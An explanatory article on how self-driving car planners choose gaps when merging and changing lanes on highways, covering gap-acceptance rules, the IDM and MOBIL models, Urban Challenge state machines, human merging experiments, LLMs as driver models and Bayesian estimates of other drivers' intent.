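# How self-driving cars decide when to merge and change lanes on highways, and how the safety of those decisions is tested

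## What does a car have to decide when it merges or changes lanes?

A car merges when it leaves one stream of traffic and joins another, most often where an entrance ramp meets a highway. A lane change is the same sideways movement between two lanes that both continue. Human drivers check their mirrors, guess what the car behind will do and adjust as they go. In a self-driving car, sensors measure the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and software called the planner uses those measurements to calculate the manoeuvre and the path. Engineers call the self-driving car whose decisions they are describing the "ego car". The following driver is the one who would be behind it after the merge.

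In driver assistance, the software steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, classes this as Level 2 in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. In driverless operation, nobody is there to correct a bad merge. In *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, the journalist Lee (2025) considers the move to driverless operation very difficult, even though supervised freeway driving is fairly easy to build.

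### The ramp and the gap

An on-ramp runs beside the highway for a while as an extra lane, the acceleration lane, before tapering away. The highway lane next to it is the target lane, and the space between two successive vehicles in that lane is a gap. Designers size the acceleration lane mainly for speed. In Texas, they follow the state transport department's *Ramp Terminal Design* and make the lane long enough for vehicles to enter at roughly the freeway's running speed. On one common layout, they aim for vehicles to be within 5 mph (8 km/h) of that speed by the point where the two lanes meet. They also leave at least 300 feet (about 90 m) for finding a gap, and prefer 1,200 feet (about 370 m) of acceleration length where traffic at the junction approaches 4,600 vehicles an hour.

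On that stretch the planner has to choose which gap to enter, how fast to enter it, and when to start moving over. Each choice limits the others. A car that speeds up comes alongside a gap further forward, and a car that moves over early has less time to match speed. People find the combination hard too. *Interchanges*, a handbook chapter from the US highway agency FHWA, describes drivers on ramps that taper from the start as switching between accelerating, searching for a gap and steering. Drivers on those ramps make the cars behind them brake more often than drivers who have a full parallel lane.

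Drivers vary a good deal in when they move over. Klitzke, Gimm and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction and Analysis of Highway On-Ramp Merging Scenarios from Naturalistic Trajectory Data*, used roadside cameras to record 144 merges at one on-ramp near Braunschweig in Germany, and analyzed the 137 that their software detected. Half of those drivers had started moving over within the first 27% of the acceleration lane, and about 80% before its midpoint. But more than half finished in the second half of the lane, and 7% were still crossing after it ended. That 7% is probably too low, because the software missed seven merges that started late and ran past the end of the lane. Including them gives about 12%.

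*Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging* (2024) found three habits in another set of German highway recordings: aggressive drivers merge near the start of the merging lane, moderate ones around the middle, and cautious ones near the end, after letting the highway traffic go by. These categories are a bit too neat, because a driver who isn't aggressive will also merge early if the lane alongside is empty.

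### Merges that can wait and merges that can't

Most lane changes are optional. A car behind a slow truck can pull out to overtake, and if no good gap comes along, it loses some time and tries again later. Other lane changes are mandatory, because the car has to reach an exit or its own lane is about to end. A forced merge is the case with a hard physical deadline: the car must finish before the lane does. (Road engineers sometimes use the phrase more loosely. In the research that FHWA describes, a forced merge is any merge that makes the vehicle behind brake or change lanes quickly.)

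Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Mandatory and Discretionary Lane Change Behaviors for Heavy Trucks*, compared 640 mandatory and 2,035 optional lane changes from recordings of everyday truck driving. The drivers were more aggressive when the change was mandatory, both in the gaps they accepted and in how they carried out the change. Truck drivers may not be typical, but it would be surprising if car drivers whose lane was ending behaved the opposite way.

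The merging driver usually has no right to the gap. A driver joining a British motorway should give priority to the traffic already on it and match its speed, according to the Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*. In the Australian state of Victoria, a driver whose marked lane ends must give way to vehicles in the lane alongside, according to Transport Victoria's *Merging lanes*. So a planner that relies on highway drivers slowing to let the car in is relying on their courtesy.

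Merges also differ in whether the planner knows in advance where the paths will meet. Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, separate merges with a known merge point, which are mostly urban, from those with an unknown one, such as highway entrances. Where two streets join into one, the planner knows the path of every car and mostly has to decide speed and order. On an acceleration lane, the self-driving car may cross over anywhere along a few hundred metres, so the planner must also choose where to merge. Hu and colleagues studied only merges with a known merge point. Their results, and others like them, may carry over to highway entrances, but this needs to be tested.

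### One merge in numbers

Suppose the ego car is doing 25 m/s (90 km/h) with 150 m of acceleration lane left, which it will cover in 6 seconds. A car in the target lane, 40 m behind, is doing 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) with clear road ahead. The ego car is 30 km/h slower than the traffic it is joining. That is a much larger speed difference than the Texas designers aim for, but a slow truck on the ramp would be enough to cause it.

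Two measures describe how tight this is. Time to collision is the number of seconds until the vehicles touch if neither changes speed, so it is the distance divided by the difference in speed:

40 m ÷ (33.3 − 25) m/s = 4.8 s

Time headway is the number of seconds the following vehicle needs to reach the leader's present position, so it is the distance divided by the follower's own speed:

40 m ÷ 33.3 m/s = 1.2 s

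Headway and time to collision can give very different results. Two cars doing 33.3 m/s with 10 m between them have a headway of only 0.3 s, but their time to collision is undefined because the distance isn't shrinking. Klitzke and colleagues found a similar case in which a vehicle merged next to a truck with almost no time between them, but the gap then grew and the danger passed.

The time to collision can also fall during a lane change, so a planner that checks only at the start can miss the danger. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) replays an ordinary lane change in which a human driver moved in front of a self-driving car. At the start, the gap was 12 m and the human's car was faster, so there was no time to collision. By the time the human's car entered the lane, the self-driving car was gaining on it and the time to collision was 2.5 s. When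 the lane change was complete, 2.5 s after it began, the gap was 5 m and the time to collision was 1.1 s.

Back on the ramp, how the merge turns out depends on the following driver. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, assume that a complete lane change takes 3 seconds. Say the ego car starts at once and holds 25 m/s throughout:

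| The following driver | Gap after 3 s, with the ego car in the lane | If nobody then does anything different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| brakes gently from the start (2 m/s²) | 24 m | the gap settles at about 23 m once the speeds match |
| holds 33.3 m/s | 15 m | the cars touch 1.8 s later |
| speeds up (1 m/s²) | 10.5 m | the cars touch 0.9 s later |

Real drivers would react. A driver who held speed until the ego car was fully in the lane, then braked immediately, would need to brake at only about 2.3 m/s² to avoid a crash. Waiting one more second raises that to about 5.2 m/s², which is hard braking. The driver who speeds up has less than a second to start braking. The starting positions and the ego car's move are the same in each case, but the result ranges from a slightly close merge to a probable crash.

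### Yielding, assertive and cooperative moves

The planner can respond in three broad ways. In a yielding move, it lets the other car go first. In an assertive move, the kind the table describes, it goes first and relies on the other driver to slow. In a cooperative move, both cars adjust so that they get through smoothly.

Yielding to the faster car means the ego car has to merge at a much lower speed. If both cars hold their speed and each is about 5 m long, the faster car clears the front of the ego car after 6.0 seconds, exactly when the lane runs out, so the ego car has to brake. Braking at 2 m/s² lets the other car past in about 4 seconds, but by then the ego car is doing 17 m/s with 65 m of lane left. That is just enough room to move over, into a lane where the traffic is going twice as fast. The next driver in that lane then faces a larger speed difference than the first driver did.

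Merging is easier for everybody when drivers cooperate. If the self-driving car accelerates at 1 m/s² while the following driver slows at 1 m/s², they reach the same speed of about 29 m/s after 4.2 seconds. They are then 23 m apart, and the self-driving car has used 113 m of its lane.

The ego car could also make the whole speed adjustment itself. By accelerating at 2 m/s², it would reach 33.3 m/s in the same 4.2 seconds, with the same 23 m behind it and about 28 m of lane to spare. This is roughly how the ramp is supposed to work, and it is probably the best choice if the car has a strong engine and the lane ahead is empty, but it depends on the following driver not accelerating. If that driver accelerates at 1 m/s² at the same time, the gap is only 14 m after 4.2 seconds and still shrinking.

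The simplest planners compare numbers like these with limits set in advance. Deciding how much room a merging car should leave is a separate problem, because the numbers alone don't determine how close is too close.

### Why the choice is hard

The planner can't observe what the other driver intends. According to Liu and colleagues, whether a driver proceeds or yields depends partly on the positions and speeds of the two cars, and partly on driving style, personality and mood, which no sensor measures. Researchers often combine these into a single hidden quantity called the driver type, which is how willing a driver is to let another car in. The planner has to estimate it from the car's movement, which is hard at first. One second after the start, the driver who brakes gently is only 1 m further back than the one who holds speed. The 2 m/s difference in speed is easier to detect, but a driver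 may slow down for reasons unrelated to the merging car.

The other driver is also reacting to the ego car. A following driver who sees a car drift towards the line may ease off the accelerator, or may speed up to close the gap. The planner therefore has to predict what that driver will do if the ego car moves over now, which may differ from what the driver would do if the ego car stayed in its lane. Meanwhile, the following driver is guessing what the ego car will do. For this reason, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025), a survey of planning methods, describes the on-ramp as a classic two-player problem. According to the survey, the on-ramp also differs from ordinary highway driving because the interaction is asymmetric and there is little space or time.

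A self-driving car that is unsure what another driver will do can usually wait and watch, but on a ramp it has limited time before the lane ends. If moving over takes 3 seconds and the lane ends in 6, a car holding its speed must start within 3 seconds. If it waits that long, a following driver who has also held speed will be 15 m behind instead of 40 m. The planner will know more about the driver but have a much smaller gap to merge into.

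FHWA describes a simulator experiment in which drivers used only their mirrors to judge whether a freeway lane change was safe. The overtaking car was 10 to 25 mph faster than their own, a range that includes the 19 mph difference in the example. When it was 100 to 200 feet (30 to 60 m) back, nearly all the older drivers judged the change unsafe, and those aged 75 and over took about 2.1 seconds on average to decide. Unlike the car on the ramp, they were not in a lane that was about to end. A driver who took 2.1 seconds on this ramp would have used up most of the time available and, after judging the merge unsafe, would still have to decide what to do next.

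A planner can make the deadline less strict by starting to move and keeping the option to turn back. Liu and colleagues allow their ego car to abort a lane change and return to its own lane. Human drivers also do this, for instance after misjudging the speed of a car on the highway. But turning back uses up some of the remaining lane, so the car has less room when it decides again.

Liu and colleagues point out that a planner that is too aggressive runs into conflict with drivers who mean to proceed, while one that is too cautious yields even to drivers who were about to let it in, and may fail to merge. Hu and colleagues criticize the conservative methods they saw in the industry for ignoring how cooperative other drivers are. In dense traffic, a car using such a method may never get onto the main road. Merging is harder once the car has stopped at the end of the ramp. Accelerating at 2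 m/s², it needs about 17 seconds to reach 33.3 m/s, and traffic already moving at that speed gains about 280 m on it in that time. Unless another driver slows down, the car has to wait for a gap of more than 280 m.

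## How do fixed rules choose a gap, and where do they fail?

A fixed-rule planner responds to a given traffic situation in a way engineers chose beforehand, regardless of who is driving the nearby cars. The simplest such rule is gap acceptance, in which the car moves over if the gap beside it is larger than a critical size and otherwise keeps looking for one that is.

### Accepting a gap

The planner measures the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane. It converts both to times, because a distance that is ample at 50 km/h is tight at 120 km/h, and compares each time with a minimum. If the minimum is one second in front and one second behind, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs 25 m each way plus about 5 m for its own length, so the critical gap is about 55 m.

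Headway alone can be misleading because it doesn't account for how quickly the gap is closing. In the ramp example, the following driver's headway is 1.2 s, which passes the one-second test, although the distance is shrinking by more than 8 m every second. TU Delft's lecture slides *Lateral driving behaviour* therefore list both the gap and the speed of the future follower among the requirements for accepting a gap.

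Gap acceptance also fails when a car reaches the end of its lane without finding a satisfactory gap. In the traffic model of *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025), the car then changes lanes anyway, whatever the headway. That works for calculating traffic flow, but on a real ramp somebody would have to brake.

A more careful rule calculates how hard the driver behind would have to brake and rejects the merge if the braking would be too hard. This calculation requires a formula for how drivers follow the car ahead.

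### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used such a formula to reproduce jams on German freeways. They named it the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. In its usual form it is:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (s* ÷ s)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the vehicle in front, and s* is the gap the driver would like to have:

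s* = s₀ + v × T + (v × Δv) ÷ (2 × √(a × b))

Δv is the closing speed, meaning how much faster the driver is going than the vehicle in front. The other symbols are settings that describe the driver. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, suggest these values:

| Setting | Normal driver | Timid driver | Aggressive driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v₀, desired speed | 120 km/h | 100 km/h | 140 km/h |
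| T, desired time gap | 1.5 s | 1.8 s | 1.0 s |
| s₀, gap when standing still | 2 m | 4 m | 1 m |
| a, maximum acceleration | 1.4 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| b, comfortable braking | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

In the bracket, 1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ covers driving on an open road. It equals 1 at a standstill, so the driver accelerates at the full rate a. It is still 0.94 at half the desired speed and reaches zero at the desired speed. The last term covers braking. When the actual gap equals the desired one, this term is 1 and cancels any remaining acceleration. When the gap is half the desired size, it is 4 and the driver brakes hard.

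The desired gap is a couple of metres for standing traffic, plus the distance the driver covers in T seconds, plus an extra distance that grows with the closing speed. This last part keeps simulated drivers from crashing. *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, a textbook chapter by Treiber and Kesting, gives the example of a car approaching a stopped obstacle, with comfortable braking set at 2 m/s². If steady braking at 3 m/s² would just avoid a collision, the simulated driver brakes at 4.5 m/s² and gets the situation back under control. If 1 m/s² would be enough, the driver starts at only 0.5 m/s² and brakes harder later. The formula has no reaction time, so Treiber and Kesting consider it closer to adaptive cruise control (which holds a set distance to the car in front) than to a human driver.

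### MOBIL and the cost to other drivers

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing based their lane-change rule, MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), on such formulas. The planner calculates the acceleration each affected driver would have if the ego car were already in the target lane. It first rejects any change that would force the driver behind it in that lane to brake harder than about 4 m/s².

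The ramp example fails this test. With the normal settings, the following driver's desired gap is 2 + 50 + 83 = 135 m, but the actual gap is 40 m. The formula therefore gives braking of about 16 m/s², far beyond what a car can do. Yet steady braking at 0.9 m/s² would be just enough to avoid contact. To pass the test at these speeds, the ego car would need about 80 m behind it. If it matched the traffic's speed first, it would need 31 m. The best move in the earlier example left 23 m behind the ego car, so it would still fail.

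Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009), explain that the formula overreacts because its braking term allows for the driver in front suddenly braking to a stop as hard as possible. Human drivers count on this not happening. In one simulation, a car merges 10 m in front of another, with both doing 80 km/h. The IDM driver brakes at up to 8 m/s², although the gap isn't closing.

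Their remedy is a second estimate, which assumes that the car in front will keep its current acceleration for the next few seconds. Where the IDM brakes much harder than this estimate requires, the new formula brakes more gently. In the 80 km/h simulation, its braking stays within 2 m/s². Engineers have put a version of the formula into test cars. On the ramp, the new formula reduces the following driver's braking from 16 to about 3 m/s², which is within MOBIL's limit. MOBIL can therefore forbid or allow the same merge, with the same limit, depending on which car-following formula it uses.

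On a ramp, the end of the lane is reason enough to move. For optional lane changes, MOBIL adds a second condition, which weighs the ego car's advantage against the cost to its neighbours. Written out:

ego car's gain > politeness × neighbours' net loss + threshold

All the quantities except politeness are accelerations. The threshold prevents lane changes that bring almost no benefit. Politeness is a number, usually between 0 and 0.5, that sets how much the neighbours count.

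Suppose that changing lanes would let the ego car accelerate by 1.0 m/s² more than it can now. The new follower would lose 1.5 m/s². The old follower, who is behind the ego car in its present lane, would gain 0.2 m/s² because the road ahead clears. The neighbours' net loss is therefore 1.3 m/s². With a threshold of 0.1:

| Politeness | What the gain of 1.0 has to exceed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
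| 0 | 0.1 | change lanes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 = 0.75 | change lanes |
| 1 | 1 × 1.3 + 0.1 = 1.4 | stay |

The rule rejects the lane change when politeness is above about 0.69. If the new follower had been driving at a steady speed, braking at 1.5 m/s² would be well within the safety limit, so only the politeness term could rule out the lane change.

The old follower can also change the result. If that driver were stuck behind the ego car and stood to gain 1.0 m/s² instead of 0.2, the net loss would fall to 0.5, and the ego car would change lanes even at a politeness of 1. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes this as a "pushy" driver inducing a slower one ahead to change lanes.

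A fixed rule can give weight to other drivers' interests, but it gives every driver the same weight. It does respond to what the following driver has already done, because a driver who has eased off leaves a larger gap and the formula takes that into account. But it treats two drivers at the same distance and speed alike, even if one is about to make room and the other is about to close the gap.

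The car-following formula has the same limitation, because the planner must pick one set of driver settings for unknown drivers. In the ramp example, the normal settings require an 80 m gap and the aggressive ones only 58 m. Aggressive drivers tolerate less space, so the formula lets the ego car cut in closer in front of them. A real aggressive driver might also accelerate to keep the ego car out, which the formula doesn't account for.

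### Which rule applies when

A car also needs a way to switch between tasks such as following another car, merging and waiting at a stop sign. A finite-state machine does this with a list of states, only one of which is active at a time, and a set of conditions for moving from one to another. Teams used such machines in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars held by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

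Junior, Stanford's car, had 13 states, including ordinary driving, waiting at a stop sign and crossing an intersection. To merge, it checked stretches of road where other traffic had priority. If a vehicle there was too close, given how fast that vehicle was moving, Junior marked the stretch as busy and waited. In one qualifying test, it pulled safely into 8-second gaps in two-way traffic.

Boss, the winning car from Carnegie Mellon University, had a more detailed procedure for changing lanes. It considered the slots in front of, behind and between the vehicles in the target lane, so three vehicles gave four slots. For each slot, Boss checked whether it could reach the right position and speed in time with proper spacing, which was one vehicle length for every 10 mph of speed. A slot between two vehicles also had to be long enough for Boss and its spacing, and it could not be shrinking. On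 a one-way road, Boss then took the slot furthest forward that passed these checks.

To merge from a stop, Boss needed a window long enough to reach the speed of the traffic, plus an allowance for system delay and spacing. The window had to stay open for one second before Boss moved, in case its sensors had briefly lost track of a vehicle. This rule is sensible on slow roads, but on a highway the window would have to be longer than the roughly 17 seconds a stopped car needs to get up to speed.

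These successes came at low speed. Junior averaged about 14 mph (22 km/h) while it was running, and the course's highway section had a speed of 30 mph (48 km/h). Junior's designers also expected it to get stuck, so after a set waiting time it moved to a recovery state, and as a last resort it planned a path to a nearby map point without obeying traffic rules. It almost never needed these states in the race, largely because the organisers paused the cars whenever traffic jammed. On a highway, nobody can pause the traffic, and a car at the end of a ramp can't safely ignore the rules.

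### Dense traffic

Kesting and colleagues give about 1.4 s as a typical time gap in dense traffic. At 25 m/s that is 35 m, well short of the 55 m that the one-second rule requires. If the planner predicts that every car will hold its speed, it also predicts that this gap and the ones ahead of and behind it will still be 35 m in ten seconds, so no gap ever meets the rule and the car waits indefinitely.

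Real traffic is less even than this and has some longer gaps, but a car on a ramp encounters few of them. Once it matches the speed of the traffic, it stays beside the same two vehicles. The next gap is about 40 m away, counting the length of a car. With a speed difference of 3 m/s, the merging car needs 13 seconds to reach it and uses roughly 300 m of lane.

MOBIL does a little better because its safety condition assumes the following driver will brake. With normal settings, it still needs 21 m behind the ego car at this speed. If the ego car applies the same limit to its own braking, it also needs 21 m in front, for a total gap of 47 m including the car's length.

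The merge would be easy if the following driver helped. By slowing at 1 m/s² for about 4.5 seconds and then speeding up again at the same rate, that driver would add the 20 m still needed to satisfy the one-second rule. The industry methods that Hu and colleagues criticize relied mainly on road priority and simple predictions, such as constant speed, that don't account for this help.

Robots moving among pedestrians can fail in the same way. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

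Trautman and Krause found that the problem has little to do with individual predictions or the uncertainty in them, so predicting each person's path more accurately would do little to solve it. On the ramp, suppose a planner could forecast the target lane perfectly, but only as it would be if the ego car stayed out of it. The forecast would show gaps of 35 m all the way down the lane, but not how the following driver would respond to a car moving over.

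*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013) compared planners in real crowds. At close to one person per square metre, a planner that modelled human cooperation did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. An advanced planner without that model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to its surroundings failed above 0.55 people per square metre. These numbers don't transfer to highways, because pedestrians can stop or sidestep within a pace, but ignoring cooperation probably causes similar failures there. Freezing is also less of a problem in a crowd, because the robot can move off again at walking pace.

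### A missed merge in Arizona

On 29 April 2018 a motorist posted a video of a minivan operated by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, failing to join a freeway in the Tempe area of Arizona. The Truth About Cars' *Thwarted on the On-ramp* (2018) reports that the minivan signalled as soon as the solid line beside its lane became a broken one. There was a gap right next to it, but the vehicle behind that gap moved into the minivan's lane just as the vehicle in front of the gap braked.

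The minivan then passed two vehicles and drew level with a better gap further ahead. The line was still broken, but the minivan didn't move over. When the minivan came back into view, the line was solid again and its indicator was off. It left the freeway by the exit its lane led to.

This looks like a planner that found no acceptable gap, but the video doesn't show why. The Truth About Cars suspects that the car was cautious about the approaching solid line, which a human driver would have ignored. A large critical gap, a ban on crossing solid lines and uncertainty about the vehicle that had just braked would all look much the same from another car. The minivan had an exit to take, so it didn't have to merge, and giving up only delayed it. The clip shows that this failure can happen on a real ramp, but not how often it does.

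### What rules do well

Engineers can inspect a rule and see why it failed. During qualifying for the Urban Challenge, Stanford's team found Junior too cautious and lowered its merging distances. In the race, Junior turned left from a stop sign in front of another robot doing 20 mph (32 km/h), leaving so little room that the people in the chase car paused the other robot. DARPA judged that Junior had not broken any rules.

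The team's analysis afterwards showed that Junior had detected the other robot and calculated that there was enough room. The distances were simply too short for merging at that speed. Because the decision came down to a few numbers, the team could identify the ones to change. (The episode also shows how hard those numbers are to choose, since the old ones had been too cautious and the new ones were too bold.)

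Rules are also predictable. Given the same positions and speeds, MOBIL returns the same answer every time, so a tester can replay a bad merge, change one limit and see what difference it makes. Hu and colleagues accept that rule-based and model-based methods perform reliably, but object that these methods suit only the situations their designers had in mind and don't capture interactions between several road users.

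A rule also needs no model of what other drivers are thinking. The IDM describes how people brake, but its only inputs are speed, distance and closing speed, which adaptive cruise control already gets from its sensors. Hu and colleagues warn that a planner that treats other drivers' reactions as known may become overconfident, and therefore aggressive and potentially dangerous. A car that waits for a 55 m gap and matches the speed of the traffic starts with 25 m behind it, whatever the following driver intends.

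## How can a car tell whether another driver will let it in?

A driver merging from a ramp has to judge from how the car behind moves whether it will make room, and most people do this well enough to merge every day without trouble. Fixed rules make little use of this information, but a planner that could estimate the other driver's type could better predict when a 35 m gap is about to grow to 55 m.

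### How two people settle a merge

*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) describes an experiment in which pairs of people resolved a simulated merge. Each person saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled one of them with a gas and a brake pedal, without steering. The two lanes met at a fixed point, neither car had right of way, and both approached at about 10 m/s (36 km/h). The drivers' task was to keep their starting speed but avoid a collision, and the cars started from positions where they would always collide if both drivers kept their speed. Nine pairs drove each of 11 starting conditions ten times, and 28 of the 990 merges ended in a crash.

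Starting positions and speeds mostly decided who went first. In ten of the 11 conditions, one driver had an advantage in position, speed or both. In five of those, the same side went first every time, whichever pair was driving, and in a sixth there was one exception. The position that mattered was which car would be ahead at the merge point, and by how much, if both kept their speed. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra metre of this projected lead roughly tripled the odds of going first. But when both cars would have arrived together, the faster one usually went second, because it had started further back and was still behind when the drivers took control.

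The drivers also tended to agree from the start on who would go first. They could watch both cars for a while before they gained control, and in most merges without a crash, one driver then sped up while the other slowed down. They took longest to resolve the conflict when neither had an advantage.

This is why Siebinga and colleagues warn against inferring a driver's type only from whether the driver yields. Earlier researchers had watched recordings of congested highways and labelled drivers "rude" if they passed a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed to let it in. But the same driver might do either, depending on where the two cars were. If a driver is almost level with the ego car and carries on past it, this gives the planner very little information about the driver's type.

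Drivers did differ in how much they adjusted. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) describes a pair in which one driver made most of the speed changes and the other barely reacted. The model reproduces this with simulated drivers who keep estimating the probability of a collision and change their plan only when it passes a personal threshold. The fitted threshold was 0.49 for the active driver and 0.63 for the passive one. The simulated pairs crashed 29 times in 990 merges, almost exactly as often as the human pairs.

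In one condition, simulated drivers also sometimes misunderstood each other. One sped up, then switched to braking just as the other had started to brake in response, and the first car could stay safe only by stopping completely. Real drivers never stopped completely, but some of their misunderstandings ended in a crash.

The experiment was much simpler than a highway merge. The speeds were low, the view from above made them easier to judge, and each person met the same partner 110 times. Drivers already on a real highway usually have priority over those joining from the ramp, so they have less reason to make room, and their personality may matter more. Even in the simulator, personality mattered in the close cases, where a planner most needs help.

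### Language models in the driver's seat

Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, ran the same 11 conditions with large language models (LLMs, the software behind chatbots) in place of people, to find out whether the models could stand in for human drivers in safety tests. They used OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from the first half of 2025, and trained neither on the merging data. A separate copy of the model drove each car. Once a second, each copy received a text description of the speeds, distances and recent movements, and returned a choice to go first or yield, a short explanation, and accelerations for the next four seconds.

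Both models reproduced four of the five human patterns that the researchers checked. A car with a larger projected lead was more likely to go first and left a larger gap, and the starting difference in speed didn't change the gap. The models also held one acceleration for a while before switching to another.

They missed the effect of speed on who goes first. With the projected lead held equal, people in the faster car were less likely to go first. For o3 the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance, and for Gemini it ran in the opposite direction. Safety margins differed even more:

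| | Human pairs | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Merges that ended in a crash | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Merges in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini's average gap, which excludes crashes, looks similar to people's, but Gemini crashed nine times as often. The wording of the instructions also mattered, and its effects differed between models. When Mohammad and colleagues stopped showing o3 its own previous plan, it matched all five human patterns and crashed in 2.7% of merges. The same change cut Gemini's crash rate to 16%, but Gemini then matched only two of the patterns.

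These results are for two older models and one simple task. Still, missing the effect of speed would be a serious weakness on a ramp, because the cars' speeds differ by more than 8 m/s in the ramp example, compared with at most 0.8 m/s in the simulator.

### Turning movement into a probability

A planner can estimate the driver type with a Bayesian filter. The filter starts with a belief, which is a set of probabilities, one for each type. Each time the other car does something, the filter multiplies each probability by how likely that type of driver was to do it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

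Take just two types, drivers who will yield and drivers who won't, and start with a belief of 0.5 in each. The following driver slows slightly. Suppose that yielding drivers do this with probability 0.6, and others with probability 0.1:

yielding: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

not yielding: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

belief that the driver will yield: 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86

If the driver slows again, the same calculation starts from 0.86 and gives 0.97. The filter also learns from a driver who doesn't slow, though more slowly, because yielding drivers fail to slow four times in ten:

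| What the planner has observed | Belief that the driver will yield |
| --- | --- |
| nothing yet | 0.50 |
| slowing once | 0.86 |
| slowing twice | 0.97 |
| slowing once, then not slowing | 0.73 |
| not slowing once | 0.31 |
| not slowing twice | 0.16 |

The starting belief also matters. On a road where only one driver in five yields, the planner would start with a 0.2 probability that the driver will yield, then raise it to 0.6 after the driver slows once and 0.9 after a second time.

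The weak point is the assumed probabilities of slowing, 0.6 for drivers who intend to yield and 0.1 for those who don't. If traffic further ahead is braking, drivers who don't intend to yield slow down too. If their probability of slowing is 0.5 instead of 0.1, seeing the driver slow once raises the estimated probability of yielding only from 0.5 to 0.55. A filter that ignores the car in front of the following driver would still calculate 0.86.

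The second observation may also add less than the arithmetic implies, because the arithmetic treats the two slowings as separate pieces of evidence. Drivers in the simulator made a decision, then held the pedal steady until something changed. If the planner observes the car twice within a second, both observations may reflect the same decision, and the correct belief would be closer to 0.86 than to 0.97. At 0.86, the planner would be wrong about one driver in seven, compared with one in 37 at 0.97.

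The signals are often small, too. In the simulator merges, people's speed differed from its starting value by about 0.7 m/s on average. A planner that updates its estimate only after a large change would miss much of what they were doing.

### How much a driver cares about others

Psychologists have a finer measure than the crude types "will yield" and "won't yield". It is called social value orientation (SVO), and it is the weight a person puts on other people's outcomes compared with their own. *RACE-SM* (2024), a paper on training cars to merge, describes SVO as an angle on a ring. At 0° a person cares only about their own outcome. The weight on others grows as the angle rises, and at 90° only the other person's outcome counts. Below 0°, a person gains from the other's loss.

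SVO resembles the politeness setting in MOBIL, except that engineers choose the self-driving car's politeness in advance, while a planner estimates SVO for each driver it meets.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues at MIT applied social value orientation (SVO) to merging in 2019. Their algorithm estimates each driver's SVO, uses it to predict that driver's path, and plans the self-driving car's move from the prediction. According to the team's summary, quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, including SVO reduced prediction errors by 25% on 92 merges by human drivers. This suggests that the estimate captures something real about drivers, though better predictions don't always lead to better merges.

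Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction*, built a planner for forced merges that sorts drivers into four SVO categories. Each category has one weight for the driver's own reward and another for the reward of nearby drivers. To see how this works, suppose a following driver can keep their speed, which is worth 1.0 to them and 0.2 to the merging car, or slow down, which is worth 0.7 to them and 0.9 to the merging car. (These four values are invented. The weights are the planner's.)

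| Category | Weight on own reward | Weight on others' reward | Score for keeping speed | Score for slowing | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | slow |
| Prosocial | ½ | ½ | 0.6 | 0.8 | slow |
| Egoistic | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | keep speed |
| Competitive | ½ | −½ | 0.4 | −0.1 | keep speed |

The planner makes the probability of each move proportional to the exponential of its score, so a driver is more likely, but not certain, to choose the higher-scoring move. With the scores above, an altruistic driver slows with probability 0.67, a prosocial one with 0.55, an egoistic one with 0.43 and a competitive one with 0.38. The filter uses these probabilities the way it used 0.6 and 0.1 in the two-type example. They are close together, so seeing the driver slow once would barely change the belief. The real planner adds up scores over a six-second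 forecast, which separates the categories more clearly.

A simulated driver's own reward depends on how much weight that driver gives to keeping a safe distance, arriving sooner and avoiding effort. Li and colleagues use seven combinations of these weights. The combination makes no difference for altruistic drivers, because they ignore their own reward, which leaves 22 possible drivers. The filter starts by treating all 22 as equally likely. At each step it predicts where each would probably go, compares those predictions with where the other car actually went, and updates the probabilities. A neural network trained to imitate the full calculation makes this fast enough to use while driving.

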